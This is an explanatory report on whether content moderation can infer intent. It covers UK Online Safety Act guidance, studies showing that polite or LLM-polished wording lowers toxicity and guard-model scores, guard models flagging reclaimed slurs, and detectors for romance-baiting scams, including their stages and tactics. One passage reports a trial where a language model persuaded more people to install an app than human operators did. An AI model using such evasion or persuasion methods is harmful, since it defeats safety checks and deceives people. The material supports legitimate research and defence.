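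### How UK law infers a state of mind

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires platforms to deal with illegal content, but most of the offences that make content illegal have a mental element, which platforms cannot see directly. Under section 192, a company must judge whether content is illegal using all relevant information "reasonably available" to it, taking account of its size and of whether people or automated systems make the judgement. It must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental one, and no reasonable grounds to infer a successful defence.

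Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, explains the test in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026). "Reasonable grounds to infer" is a lower standard than the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt", and a platform's finding has no criminal consequences for the user. Ofcom accepts that firm conclusions about a poster's state of mind will never be possible in some cases. The law deals with this uncertainty by requiring evidence beyond the text but allowing platforms to act with less confidence than a conviction would need. Section 192 does not define "reasonable grounds" as a probability, so a company that uses a classifier has to choose its own threshold.

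Intent is only one of the mental elements in these offences. Others are recklessness, dishonesty and knowledge, and the definitions can vary within the UK. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, recklessness usually means the person recognised a risk and went ahead anyway, while in Scotland the usual test is what a reasonable person would have realised. A single label for "harmful intent" would merge all of these.

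Ofcom also says that when someone reposts a message, the platform should normally treat it as new content and consider the state of mind of the person who shared it. The same hateful post can therefore be illegal when a recruiter shares it and legal when a critic does, although some material, such as child sexual abuse images, is illegal whoever shares it. If a bot posted the content, section 192 directs the platform to consider the person who controls the bot or, if nobody knows who that is, the person who may be assumed to control it. Ofcom's reason is that "Bots are not alive, so cannot commit offences." The rule does not explain how to find evidence of intent when the operator may never have read the particular message.

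More information isn't always available or lawful to use. Ofcom tells companies to process only as much personal data as they need. It warns them that users sometimes make malicious reports to silence others, and that a third party's suspicion isn't enough by itself. Ofcom considers the law on certain financial offences too complicated for content moderators, so it advises companies to adopt the opinion of the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator.

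Ofcom also recognises in its guidance that a message can prepare for a crime without being illegal. Its example is an adult who is talking to a child online and intends to commit an offence but has not yet done so. The platform should then consider whether the design of its service reduces the risk. The opening message of a romance-baiting scam poses a similar problem. Limiting how many strangers a new account can contact would reduce the danger without anyone having to decide what a particular sender wants.

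### Judging harm instead

Companies can avoid some judgements about intent by writing broader rules. Ofcom notes that a platform doesn't have to decide whether content is illegal if its own terms prohibit everything the law does and it applies them properly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some approaches to moderation, especially of false information, prioritise observable harm. TikTok, for example, bans misinformation that may cause public panic, whatever the poster's intent.

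Rules that don't depend on intent are easier for annotators to apply. Annotators can ask whether a claim is false, whether a post reveals someone's address or whether a victim lost money, without guessing what the author was thinking. These rules also cover people who cause serious harm through carelessness, whom a rule that strictly required intent would not cover.

But a rule that ignored intent would also penalise people whom most moderators want to protect. The "two buttons" comment repeated two hateful claims to mock them, and a reader who missed the joke could be as hurt as by a sincere version. A journalist who quotes a threat spreads its words. Someone who believes a false evacuation order and passes it on may cause the same panic as the person who invented it. Ofcom's account of dishonesty excludes mistakes and jokes, but a platform that looked only at effects would not make that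 distinction.

Platforms often respond by adding exceptions. Meta allows some otherwise prohibited content if it is satirical, but only if the speaker is mocking or criticising the offending elements, or attributes them to someone else in order to do so. A moderator still has to decide what the speaker is trying to do, although in fewer cases than if every decision depended on it.

Harm is an awkward test for fraud and feigned concern, the two kinds of behaviour that matter most here. The harm from fraud often becomes visible too late, and a rule against causing financial loss would not cover failed attempts. Feigned concern may do harm by discouraging supporters, but a sincere critic can discourage them just as much. A platform that removed comments for having that effect would also silence honest disagreement.

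## Tests of whether classifiers reward polite phrasing

Annotators who see a comment by itself can judge its tone much more easily than its purpose, and common definitions of toxicity are based on tone. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) quote an influential one in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, which covers rude or unreasonable language that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". A scammer writes a friendly message to keep the reader in the discussion, so an annotator who applies this definition correctly will mark it as non-toxic. A classifier that learns from many such labels may treat courtesy as a sign that a message is harmless.

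### How rudeness labels set the weights

An invented classifier with only two features shows how this could happen. It counts the hostile phrases in a message and the courtesies, such as greetings and compliments, and then computes a score:

score = sigmoid(−2 + 3 × hostile phrases − 1 × courtesies)

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), converts any number x into a score between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when x is 0, more when x is positive and less when x is negative. Suppose the platform acts on any score above 0.5.

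| Message | Hostile phrases | Courtesies | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Lisbon message, from a scammer | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0.02 |
| The Lisbon message, from a newcomer | 0 | 2 | −4 | 0.02 |
| "The meeting is at noon" | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| A joking threat to kill a housemate over unwashed dishes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |

The classifier flags the housemate's message but not the scammer's. It scores the scammer's message as less harmful than a plain announcement because the greeting and the compliment lower the score.

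The weights of 3 and −1 would come from training. Every weight starts at 0, so the program initially gives every message a score of 0.5. For each example, it subtracts its score from the label, which is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. It then multiplies the difference by the number of times a feature appears and by a small fraction, say a tenth, and adds the result to that feature's weight. At first, a toxic comment with one hostile phrase would raise the weight for hostile phrases by 0.05, and a non-toxic comment with two courtesies would lower the weight for courtesies by 0.1. If annotators call most hostile comments toxic but hardly any courteous ones, thousands of these changes will leave hostile phrases with a positive weight and courtesies with a negative one.

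The same procedure could produce the opposite result. If the labels came from fraud investigations, and scammers greeted and complimented strangers more often than honest users did, courtesies would get a positive weight. If both groups were equally courteous, the weight would be near 0. Real classifiers have millions of weights or more and take account of word order, so the example can't show how large the effect is in practice. But it shows that a classifier's treatment of courtesy depends on what the labels record, which supports the explanation that developers never trained classifiers to look for intent.

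Giving a toxicity classifier more context would not necessarily solve the problem. Berezin and colleagues argue that toxicity is a property of an exchange between people, and that a message is toxic when its audience thinks it breaks a norm and feels stress as a result. This would explain why classifiers that use only text flag friendly uses of slurs and miss coded abuse. But Berezin and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition, so a flirtatious joke can be toxic even if the speaker meant it kindly. The Lisbon message would not be toxic while the victim enjoyed the conversation, so even a perfect toxicity detector with access to the whole exchange would not flag it.

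### Rewording a message

The most direct test would vary only a message's politeness and check whether its score changed. Chen and Chen (2026) came close to this in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, a study of writing assistants. They used four openly available language models to polish comments that people had already rated for toxicity, then ran a classifier trained on human writing on both versions.

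The classifier's scores for the original comments had a correlation of 0.83 with the human ratings. When the researchers asked models only for a polished version with the same meaning, the model that made the most changes altered about 36% of the words, and the correlation for its versions fell to 0.35. Classifiers for topic and sentiment did about as well on these versions as on the originals. A general-purpose language model that rated the comments without special training had a similar drop in correlation on toxicity, from 0.52 to 0.19. Given the same request, the model that made the fewest changes altered about 10% of the words, which had little effect on the scores.

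Chen and Chen also translated the comments into German and back, which rewords them without making them more polite. This changed about 21% of the words but lowered the correlation only to 0.76, so rewording alone doesn't explain most of the loss.

However, the rewriting did not always preserve the meaning. In one of Chen and Chen's examples, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became a neutral prediction that another incident would occur. This removed the insult, so a classifier may be correct to give the new sentence a lower score. They compared all scores with ratings of the original comments and did not ask people to rate the rewritten ones. Their experiment shows that classifier scores reflect a writer's hostility less well when the wording is softened, but it doesn't show that classifiers miss hostility that human readers would still notice.

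Chen and Chen then retrained the classifier on polished comments, which recovered 39% of the lost correlation, so that part of the loss was due to training. Much of the rest may have been due to information that was no longer in the text, although a larger classifier might have recovered more. It may therefore be partly right, for the same messages, both that developers never trained classifiers for the task and that nobody can tell intent from a text.

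Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, made much smaller changes and tested newer models. They began with 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had rated. Among comments the raters considered non-toxic, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those with no second-person words, such as "you" or "your", and 51% of those with four or more. Individual human raters, judged against the majority of the others, flagged 6% and 10%.

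People may say "you" more often when they are arguing, so Yue and Vance also edited the comments. When they changed "you" to "they" in clearly non-toxic replies from deep in a thread, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28% to 20%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a larger model, it fell from 34% to 22%. Changing "they" to "you" in other comments raised the share flagged. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they".

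Changing a pronoun can also change the meaning. "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" insults the reader. Changing "you" to "they" makes somebody else the target. Haiku flagged only the "you" version, which is defensible, although none of the human raters had called that version toxic. The raters saw each comment alone, but the missing context doesn't seem to have made them too lenient. When another group saw a sample of replies along with the comments they answered, they called only 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters.

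These results show that recent models still respond to small differences in wording that matter much less to people. They don't show that the models reward politeness, because Yue and Vance changed whom a comment addressed while trying to keep its tone the same.

*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses a design that could be adapted to test politeness. It takes a chatbot's reply, generates 15 to 18 paraphrases that serve the same purpose, and checks whether any of them changes a guard model's verdict. It tests several models, including two sizes of Llama Guard 3. Because the paraphrases differ in style generally, it wouldn't be clear whether politeness changed a verdict. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they meant the same thing, and it may have missed some changes in meaning.

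A cleaner experiment would have people write courteous and blunt versions of the same message, have other people confirm that both express the same aim, and then test current models on both. None of these three studies did that. The claim that today's models treat polite text more leniently therefore rests on indirect evidence from how annotators label comments, what happened when older models polished them, and what classifiers miss in practice.

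### Hateful content in a civil tone

Researchers had noticed polite hate speech well before these experiments. *Very Fine People* (Hemphill, 2022), a report for the Anti-Defamation League, compared about 275,000 posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront and 756,000 tweets from an "alt-right" network with 510,000 ordinary Reddit comments. Stormfront users swore less than Reddit users and seldom used racial slurs. But they wrote constantly about race, and the words "white" or "whites" appeared in 19% of their posts.

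Hemphill concluded that platforms were missing "polite but toxic speech" because their tools relied too heavily on profanity. The word counts support this only indirectly, since they don't show how any classifier scored the posts. The tweets also came from accounts that were still online, so Twitter might already have removed the ruder ones. Hemphill thought this unlikely and added that, if true, it would mean Twitter removed white supremacist posts only when they were profane.

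Hemphill then trained a logistic regression classifier like the invented one above, but with a weight for each word and two-word phrase. It distinguished Stormfront comments from Reddit comments with 91% accuracy, and the term that pointed most strongly to Stormfront was "anti-white". Courteous wording therefore didn't prevent the classifier from recognising where a comment came from once it had suitable labels. But this task was easier than moderation because the classifier could succeed by recognising the subject. Reddit users often discussed games and films, while Stormfront users discussed politics and race. The labels also recorded only which site a comment came from, and an anti-racist who quoted "anti-white" might have looked like a Stormfront user.

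To study the problem more directly, researchers need labels that record tone and content separately. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, produced these for 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset, a widely used test in which each picture with its caption already had a single label, hateful or not. Two experts and a trained non-expert judged each meme for incivility, meaning a rude or dismissive tone, and for intolerance, meaning content that attacks or excludes people, such as racist stereotypes. The experts agreed well with each other, with kappas of 0.77 and 0.78, but only moderately with the third annotator. The majority vote gave these results:

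| | Tolerant | Intolerant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% | 56% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% | 44% |
| Total | 63% | 37% | 100% |

About one in six intolerant memes was civil in tone. The original label covered some of these. Of the civil memes, 10% (about 114) were labeled hateful, and they made up roughly a sixth of all memes with that label.

These results complicate the idea that classifiers learn tone because their labels record it. The hateful label matched the new intolerance label on 89% of memes (correlation 0.76) and the incivility label on 80% (correlation 0.59). The dataset's definition of hatefulness was an attack on people over characteristics such as race, religion or disability, and annotators seem to have applied it fairly well. The label often missed intolerance towards political opponents. Only 35% of those memes had the hateful label, compared with 92% of the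 racist ones, and the definition explains this better than tone does because it doesn't mention politics.

Herrmann and colleagues then trained two openly available models that read both images and text. They trained each model once on the hateful label and once on the new labels, and scored each version against the kind of label it was trained on.

| Model | Label | Harmful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
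|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | Hateful | 75% | 1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | Intolerant | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Hateful | 58% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Intolerant | 36% | 9% |

With the new labels, both models missed far fewer harmful memes. But they also flagged more harmless ones, and the two versions of each model were scored against different labels, so the table doesn't show that the new labels made either model better at the same task. Another comparison does test this, by having both models predict the original hateful label. Training on both kinds of label together raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 77% to 82% and LLaVA-1.6's from 73% to 76%.

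The error rates combine civil and uncivil memes, so they can't show whether the models missed the civil ones more often. GPT-5.1, which Herrmann and colleagues tested without extra training, missed only 17% of hateful memes and flagged 22% of harmless ones. The tendency to miss harmful memes may therefore be specific to small models trained on a few thousand examples.

Published examples of missed posts are also mixed evidence. *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) tested several moderation systems on ten earlier datasets combined. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74 on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe posts. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both let through a post that expressed amazement at seeing a woman park a car well, which annotators had labelled sexist. The post contains no rude words, so it fits the idea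 that these systems miss hostility in a mild tone.

But Llama Guard and OpenAI's service also passed a post that described a group of people with an obscenity, which a system that relied on rude words should have caught. Some labels look wrong. One post in the combined dataset reports that police had fired tear gas while a crowd called for peace. The dataset labels it unsafe, apparently because one of the earlier datasets classified tweets by whether they concerned violent protest. A system that passes that post has not necessarily made a mistake. Machlovi and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate difficult cases, so the examples don't show how common each kind of error is.

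### Harmless speech in rough words

If classifiers rely on rough wording, they should also flag people who use it harmlessly. Reclaimed slurs are a good test because members of a group sometimes express pride or friendship with a slur that others have used to insult them, so the same word can be hostile or friendly depending on who says it.

For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which they call the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. They recruited 21 annotators from the groups the slurs target: Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women. For each post, the annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report it as hate speech if its author belonged to the group, and if its author did not.

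The researchers compared the share of annotators who would report each post with Perspective's score for identity attacks. Perspective gives a post the same score in both cases. The average gaps between the score and the annotators' answers were as follows.

| Slur | If the author belongs to the group | If the author does not |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
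| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

For the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to what Black annotators wanted for outsiders and far from what they wanted for Black authors. No post containing the word scored below 0.40. For the b-word, the scores were slightly closer to what annotators wanted for in-group authors than for outsiders. Chance and colleagues treat the scores as probabilities, which Hartmann and colleagues dispute, so the size of each gap between the scores and the annotators' preferences is hard to interpret. The difference between the two columns is more reliable because both use the same scores for the same posts.

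Some of the largest gaps involved words that had an innocent explanation unrelated to reclaiming a slur. One post said that smoking twenty cigarettes at once was insane, but used a British slang word for cigarettes that is also a slur. Another paraphrased a song lyric. Perspective gave the word a high score in both cases.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), a second study of the same posts, tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models, with Perspective as a baseline. It compared each system's output with the annotators' majority view of whether the post used the slur in a reclaimed or a derogatory way. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, so the best system agreed with the annotators only somewhat more than would be expected by chance, and the worst agreed less than chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, and only two of the systems, both with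 extra instructions, were right more often than a program that called every post reclaimed would have been.

WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers built it to check requests to chatbots, so social media posts fall outside its intended use, but a platform that used it to remove posts would silence people who reclaim these words. Llama Guard 3's policy bans content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people over characteristics such as race. A friendly use within the group does neither, yet the model often flagged these posts as hate, especially those with the n-word or the f-word.

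Chance and Chang also added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions of the systems that accept them. F1 for finding reclaimed uses rose for four systems and fell for two. ShieldGemma improved the most, from 0.45 to 0.64, but largely by becoming more lenient in general, which also made it more likely to miss real insults. Its average estimate that a post broke the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

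Low agreement with the annotators isn't always a failure of the classifier, because the annotators also disagreed with one another. Chance and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for more than two judges. Across all the questions, alpha averaged 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The annotators also came from networks for people who work in AI, so they may not be typical of their communities. The systems in the second study included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are well behind current models.

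These weaknesses make the exact kappas unreliable, but they don't explain why a system would flag every reclaimed use. The simplest explanation is that it reacted to the word itself. The annotators' disagreement also supports part of the theoretical argument about intent, because even people who knew the slang and belonged to the group often couldn't tell from a short post what its author meant. For many posts, their answer depended on who they thought the author was.

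### When tone is useful evidence

Developers have good reasons to let classifiers use tone. In the meme study by Herrmann and colleagues, 84% of intolerant memes were uncivil, compared with 21% of tolerant ones. As evidence of intolerance, an uncivil tone therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 4, and a civil tone about 0.2. The figures would differ on a real platform, because the memes were chosen to make a difficult test. They also don't justify acting on tone alone, since a ratio of 4 is weak evidence where intolerant posts are rare.

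A post's tone also correlates with the toxicity of its replies. Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, studied 1.4 million Reddit posts and sampled up to ten direct replies to each. Among posts on controversial subjects, those that asked more questions tended to get less toxic replies (a correlation of −0.44). The correlation was weaker for longer and more varied explanations (−0.18) and for hedges such as "perhaps" (−0.16), and was only −0.06 for expressions of thanks.

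A post's own toxicity was only weakly correlated with the toxicity of its replies (0.26). About 8% of posts were toxic, and roughly three quarters of those got at least one toxic reply, but so did about half of the non-toxic posts. How controversial the subject was correlated more strongly with toxic replies (0.48).

Seckin and colleagues did not change the wording of any posts, so they can't show that asking a question makes replies kinder. People who ask questions may choose calmer subjects or write in friendlier communities. The researchers also used OpenAI's moderation model to decide which posts and replies were toxic. If that model gives low toxicity scores to courteous replies whatever their purpose, some threads that look constructive may contain polite contempt.

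These patterns are still useful to a platform that wants to warn moderators about threads likely to turn abusive, because the aim is to predict how people will talk to one another. They are much less useful for judging a commenter's intent. Someone who asks one polite question after another to exhaust an opponent is using the feature most strongly associated with calm replies. The opponent may answer each question patiently, and the exchange would then score as a success on every measure of tone.

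## Controlled tests on scam conversations

A romance-baiting scammer who asks about someone's week, remembers the answer and asks again the next day will score well on any measure of tone. These scammers can wait weeks before mentioning money, whereas a scam advertisement has to make its offer in a single post. Some researchers have tested whether general moderation tools detect such conversations, and others have built detectors specifically for them.

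### The stages of a romance-baiting scam

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports interviews with five scam victims and 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most of the insiders were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. From these accounts, the researchers describe a scam in three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker.

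In the Hook stage, workers contact strangers in bulk, often by pretending to have the wrong number or using a false dating profile. They ask about the target's job, family and investment experience, and drop people who seem to have little money. They encourage the others to move to an encrypted app, where the first platform can no longer see the conversation. The Lisbon message would belong to this stage.

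The Line stage lasts for weeks or months. Workers write to the victim every day, follow scripts, invent a personal history and gradually present themselves as successful investors. Senior staff then take over in the Sinker stage and steer the victim to a fake investment site. The site shows invented profits and often pays out small withdrawals at first. When the victim tries to withdraw more, the scammers demand fees or claim that the account is frozen.

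In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, before any request for money. The handover to senior staff makes detection harder. If a worker uses a company's chatbot to write the friendly messages and a manager writes the request by hand, the company never sees the request. In a week-long trial, 22 people each chatted with a language model and a human operator, believing both were human. They trusted the model more, and 46% installed a harmless app at its request, compared with 18% for the human operators.

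### What three moderation tools flagged

Gressel and colleagues then tested Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's moderation tool and Perspective on 1,000 conversations, 250 of each of four kinds. They considered it unethical to send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write all 1,000. Each romance-baiting conversation covered seven days, with 30 to 50 messages a day, and included only the Hook and Line stages. They based the instructions on a real scammers' playbook and asked for tactics such as flattery, invented hardships and hints of wealth.

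GPT-4.1 checked that the required tactics were present, and three experts on these scams reviewed a random 40% of the conversations. The researchers kept only the conversations that passed. For comparison, they generated tax scams, which are short and threatening, and e-commerce scams, in which the scammer pretends to have overpaid and presses the victim to return the difference. Ordinary chats served as a control.

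The tools classified each message separately, and one flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation.

| Conversations flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting scams | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

OpenAI's tool flagged 47 of the 250 romance-baiting scams, yet Gressel and colleagues concluded that no tool had detected any. *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a flag counted as correct only if a language model judged the content behind it to be harmful, whereas normally any flag on a scam would count. Every flag on a romance-baiting conversation failed this check. For example, OpenAI's tool labelled one message as harassment because the sender wrote "I'm rooting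 for your awkwardness". A moderator reviewing that flag would see a friendly remark and dismiss it, with no reason to suspect fraud.

Counting a flag only when a judge finds the flagged content harmful is sensible, but it makes a score near zero almost inevitable. If each message in the trust-building stages looks harmless by itself, the judge will reject nearly every flag. The result shows that the tools found no harmful messages, but not whether the conversations as a whole contained evidence of a scam.

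The flags may not be useful for finding scams, even though OpenAI's tool flagged 47 scams and only one ordinary chat, because long conversations give a tool more chances to make a mistake. An error on one message in about 1,300 would be enough to flag 19% of conversations with 280 messages, a typical length in the romance-baiting set, but only 1.5% of conversations with 20 messages. Flirtatious teasing may also resemble harassment more than ordinary small talk does. To tell whether the flags had anything to do with fraud, the researchers would have needed a control group of honest couples who flirted for a week.

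Gressel and colleagues report these errors as a "false positive rate" of 100%, but they mean the share of flags that were wrong. By the usual definition, the rate was at most 0.4%.

### A missing category or a missing sign

OpenAI's tool and Perspective flagged none of the tax scams, although the scammers made threats and demanded money. Both tools check mainly for abusive language and have no category for fraud, so they would probably have missed any politely worded fraud. Their failure on romance-baiting scams is therefore weak evidence of how hard those scams are to detect.

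Llama Guard 3's results are more informative because its categories include non-violent crimes. It flagged almost all of the tax scams and three quarters of the e-commerce scams, so it can evidently detect some fraud. But it flagged only five romance-baiting conversations, all for the wrong reasons. The lack of a suitable category doesn't explain this, and the simplest explanation is that no single message gave the scam away.

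If a tool lacks a fraud category, a developer can add one and train it on examples. But if a scammer's message is the same as one an honest person would send, a new category won't help without evidence beyond the message itself.

Some evidence of fraud may be in the rest of the conversation. A sender might flatter someone on Monday, mention a profitable investment on Wednesday and give a different account of their job on Friday. These messages might be alarming together, though none would be alone. Because the test gave Llama Guard one message at a time, it can't distinguish a conversation with no signs of fraud from one whose signs are spread over several days.

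The synthetic text is another limitation. A model following a list of tactics may write more stereotyped scams than a person would, which should have made them easier to catch. It may also leave out the inconsistencies and awkward phrases that reveal real scammers.

### Newer guard models

Llama Guard 3 dates from 2024, and its successor has done much better on similar material. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with Gressel's, tested moderation tools on several kinds of scam conversation written by GPT-4.1. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of scams a tool flags and the share of harmless conversations it leaves alone. A tool that flags nothing scores 0.50.

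On romance scams, Llama Guard 4 scored 0.94 and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations on related subjects. These figures imply a recall of about 91%. OpenAI's tool and Perspective both scored 0.50.

At least three things differed from the earlier test. The model was newer, it received each conversation as a single text, and the conversations probably progressed further into the scam. Rozenfeld and colleagues' rule for detecting romance scams applies only if the scammer instructs the victim to do something, such as buy or send something, or mentions a means of payment. Their conversations therefore seem to go beyond trust-building. Llama Guard 4 may be better at spotting a scam in its early stages, or the conversations may have given it more evidence.

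Other recent tools are harder to compare. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes without a default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents another guard model, had to supply one to include gpt-oss-safeguard in its evaluation. Any test of gpt-oss-safeguard on scams would likewise depend on how well the supplied policy described them.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026 but will close in a few weeks. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February and won't help existing users move to another service. Platforms will lose a toxicity scorer, but the closure won't reduce their ability to detect these scams.

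### Detectors that follow the conversation

Some detectors identify which stage a scam has reached. In *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot for the messaging app Line that uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort text into seven stages. They tested it on 152 Reddit passages about romance scams, without surrounding context, and it chose the right stage for 100.

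The chatbot correctly identified the stage of 74% of passages from the grooming stage, when the scammer builds trust, but only 29% of those from "the sting", when the scammer first asks for money. The low figure is less worrying than it looks because in all 20 errors the chatbot chose the next stage, in which the scammer keeps asking for money, so it still placed the passage among the demands for money.

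A more serious problem is that every passage came from a scam, so the test can't measure how often the chatbot would mistake an honest message for a scam. Many passages were also descriptions by victims or their relatives, such as "My grandmother met a man on Facebook Dating". Someone who posts that sentence in a discussion of scams already suspects the man, but the grandmother may have seen only friendly messages from him.

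In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, Tan, See and Kok (2025) assembled 902 mostly synthetic scam conversations. They trained a language model on 812 of them to predict a scammer's next message and tested it on the other 90. The user sees the prediction beside the other person's actual reply, and a close match suggests a scam. This should work best when scammers follow a distinctive script. It may work less well during the Line stage, when the model might predict a kind question about the user's day that an honest friend could also send.

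*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) provides the best evidence that reading the whole conversation helps. After the first three messages, a language model in the system summarises the conversation, compares who the sender claims to be with who they appear to be, and rates the threat. It updates the summary every five messages if it sees no threat and every two if the threat is high. In a separate step, the system uses the summary, the latest messages and the results of checks on any links or phone numbers to decide whether the conversation is heading towards a scam.

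They tested it on two collections. LoveFraud02 contains 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters, with a median length of 469 messages. The researchers removed everything after the victim had paid or the fraud had come to light. Their own benchmark, ConScamBench-278, contains 128 scams of eight types, all but 18 of them real, and 150 harmless conversations. With the same underlying language model, the results depended heavily on how much of the conversation the model could use.

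| What the classifier used | Scams found in LoveFraud02 | Scams found in ConScamBench-278 | False alarms in ConScamBench-278 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message separately | 7% | 25% | 0.7% |
| The last six messages | 48% | 61% | 0% |
| The whole transcript at once | 98% | 97% | 1.3% |
| The full system, with its running summary | 100% | 98% | 2.7% |

The difference between the first row and the last two is far too large to be due to chance in a few conversations. It suggests that much of the apparent difficulty of reading intent from text comes from giving the classifier too little text. The running summary adds little accuracy over reading the whole transcript. Its main advantages are that it costs less to run on long chats and can warn the user during the conversation.

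But the benchmark probably leaves out some of the hardest scams. Adnan and colleagues included a conversation as a scam only if its source had identified it as one, it matched a known script, and two cybersecurity researchers confirmed the label. A conversation in which the scammer departed from the usual scripts might not have qualified.

The system missed two scams. One was an investment scam that read like a conversation between acquaintances and never reached a payment, a link or a request for secrecy. The other began with a message supposedly sent to a wrong number, and the short exchange ended before the scammer tried to befriend the recipient. The researchers knew that these were scams because of where they had found them, but the system had little chance of telling from the text alone.

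### Warnings before the request for money

A detector helps a victim most if it raises an alarm before the scammer asks for money. In LoveFraud02, the system raised its first alarm after a median of six messages and a mean of nine. Since half of the conversations had at least 469 messages, most of these warnings probably came long before the request.

LoveFraud02 contains no honest conversations, so a program that called every conversation a scam after the first message would also have found all 83, and sooner. The language model may also have recognised the roles the fraudsters played, such as military officers, oil workers, doctors and celebrities, because these are familiar in romance fraud. A detector has less to recognise when someone claims only to have moved to town recently.

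In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect when a scammer is about to make the final demand, usually for money or personal information. They began with 177,989 reports that the public sent to the Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation. Language models extracted 11,573 conversations from these reports and divided each into initial contact, engagement and the final stage.

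The researchers measured performance by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a point close to the final stage than to an earlier one. Random guessing would score 50%. BERT, a small language model that they trained on the task, scored 83%. A program that used only the number of turns so far scored 78%. Four general-purpose language models without special training did worse than that program, scoring between 63% and 70%.

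The warnings also came late, an average of 1.3 to 2 turns before the final stage, when Sun and colleagues set each model's threshold to allow false alarms at 10% of the earlier points. The turn counter's warnings came 1.8 turns before the final stage on average, slightly earlier than BERT's.

These results don't contradict the early warnings in LoveFraud02, because the tasks differ. Every conversation in PreScam is a scam, and the models had to predict when the demand would come. A model might detect a scam at once but fail to predict whether the request will come tomorrow or next month. The conversations also come from victims' recollections, which probably leave out most uneventful messages, so two turns in the dataset could span several days. Sun and colleagues do acknowledge that the initial contact, and sometimes the first exchange after it, can be too ambiguous to reveal a scam.

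*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) accounts for this ambiguity in its labels. Its detector distinguishes turns that only advance the scammer's story from turns that contain evidence of a scam, and it records where the first evidence appears. Scoring warnings before and after that point separately would show whether a detector anticipated the scam or recognized it only once there was evidence.

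The rental-scam test in *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating suspicious wording from the fraud itself. The researchers created 300 synthetic conversations between a prospective tenant and someone offering a home. In 240 of them, something was wrong, such as a contact who had no authority over the property or a payment request that bypassed the landlord's usual system. The researchers wrote each case in a suspicious, a neutral and a reassuring style without changing the facts. After each stage of the conversation, a model could let it continue, advise the tenant to verify something, give a warning or stop it. Any of the last three counted as stepping in.

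| Model | Stepped in before the unsafe request | Stepped in on legitimate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 2% |

Llama 3.1 8B stepped in on a larger share of legitimate conversations than of scams, so its warnings did not help distinguish the two in this test. It also responded to tone, stepping in on 33% of the scams in a suspicious style but only 18% of those in a neutral style. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified what was wrong in 81% of the scams in each of the three styles. Reacting to wording is therefore a weakness of particular models, and at least one general-purpose model largely avoided it here.

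The rental scams offered more evidence than a friendly message from a stranger does. Each conversation came with public information about the property, and in half of the scams this information contradicted the contact's claim to represent the company or control the property. A careful reader could find the contradiction before the contact asked for documents and a fee. Even so, the models struggled when the company was real but the contact had no control over the home. GPT-4o intervened in 15 of these 60 cases, and its first intervention never identified the problem.

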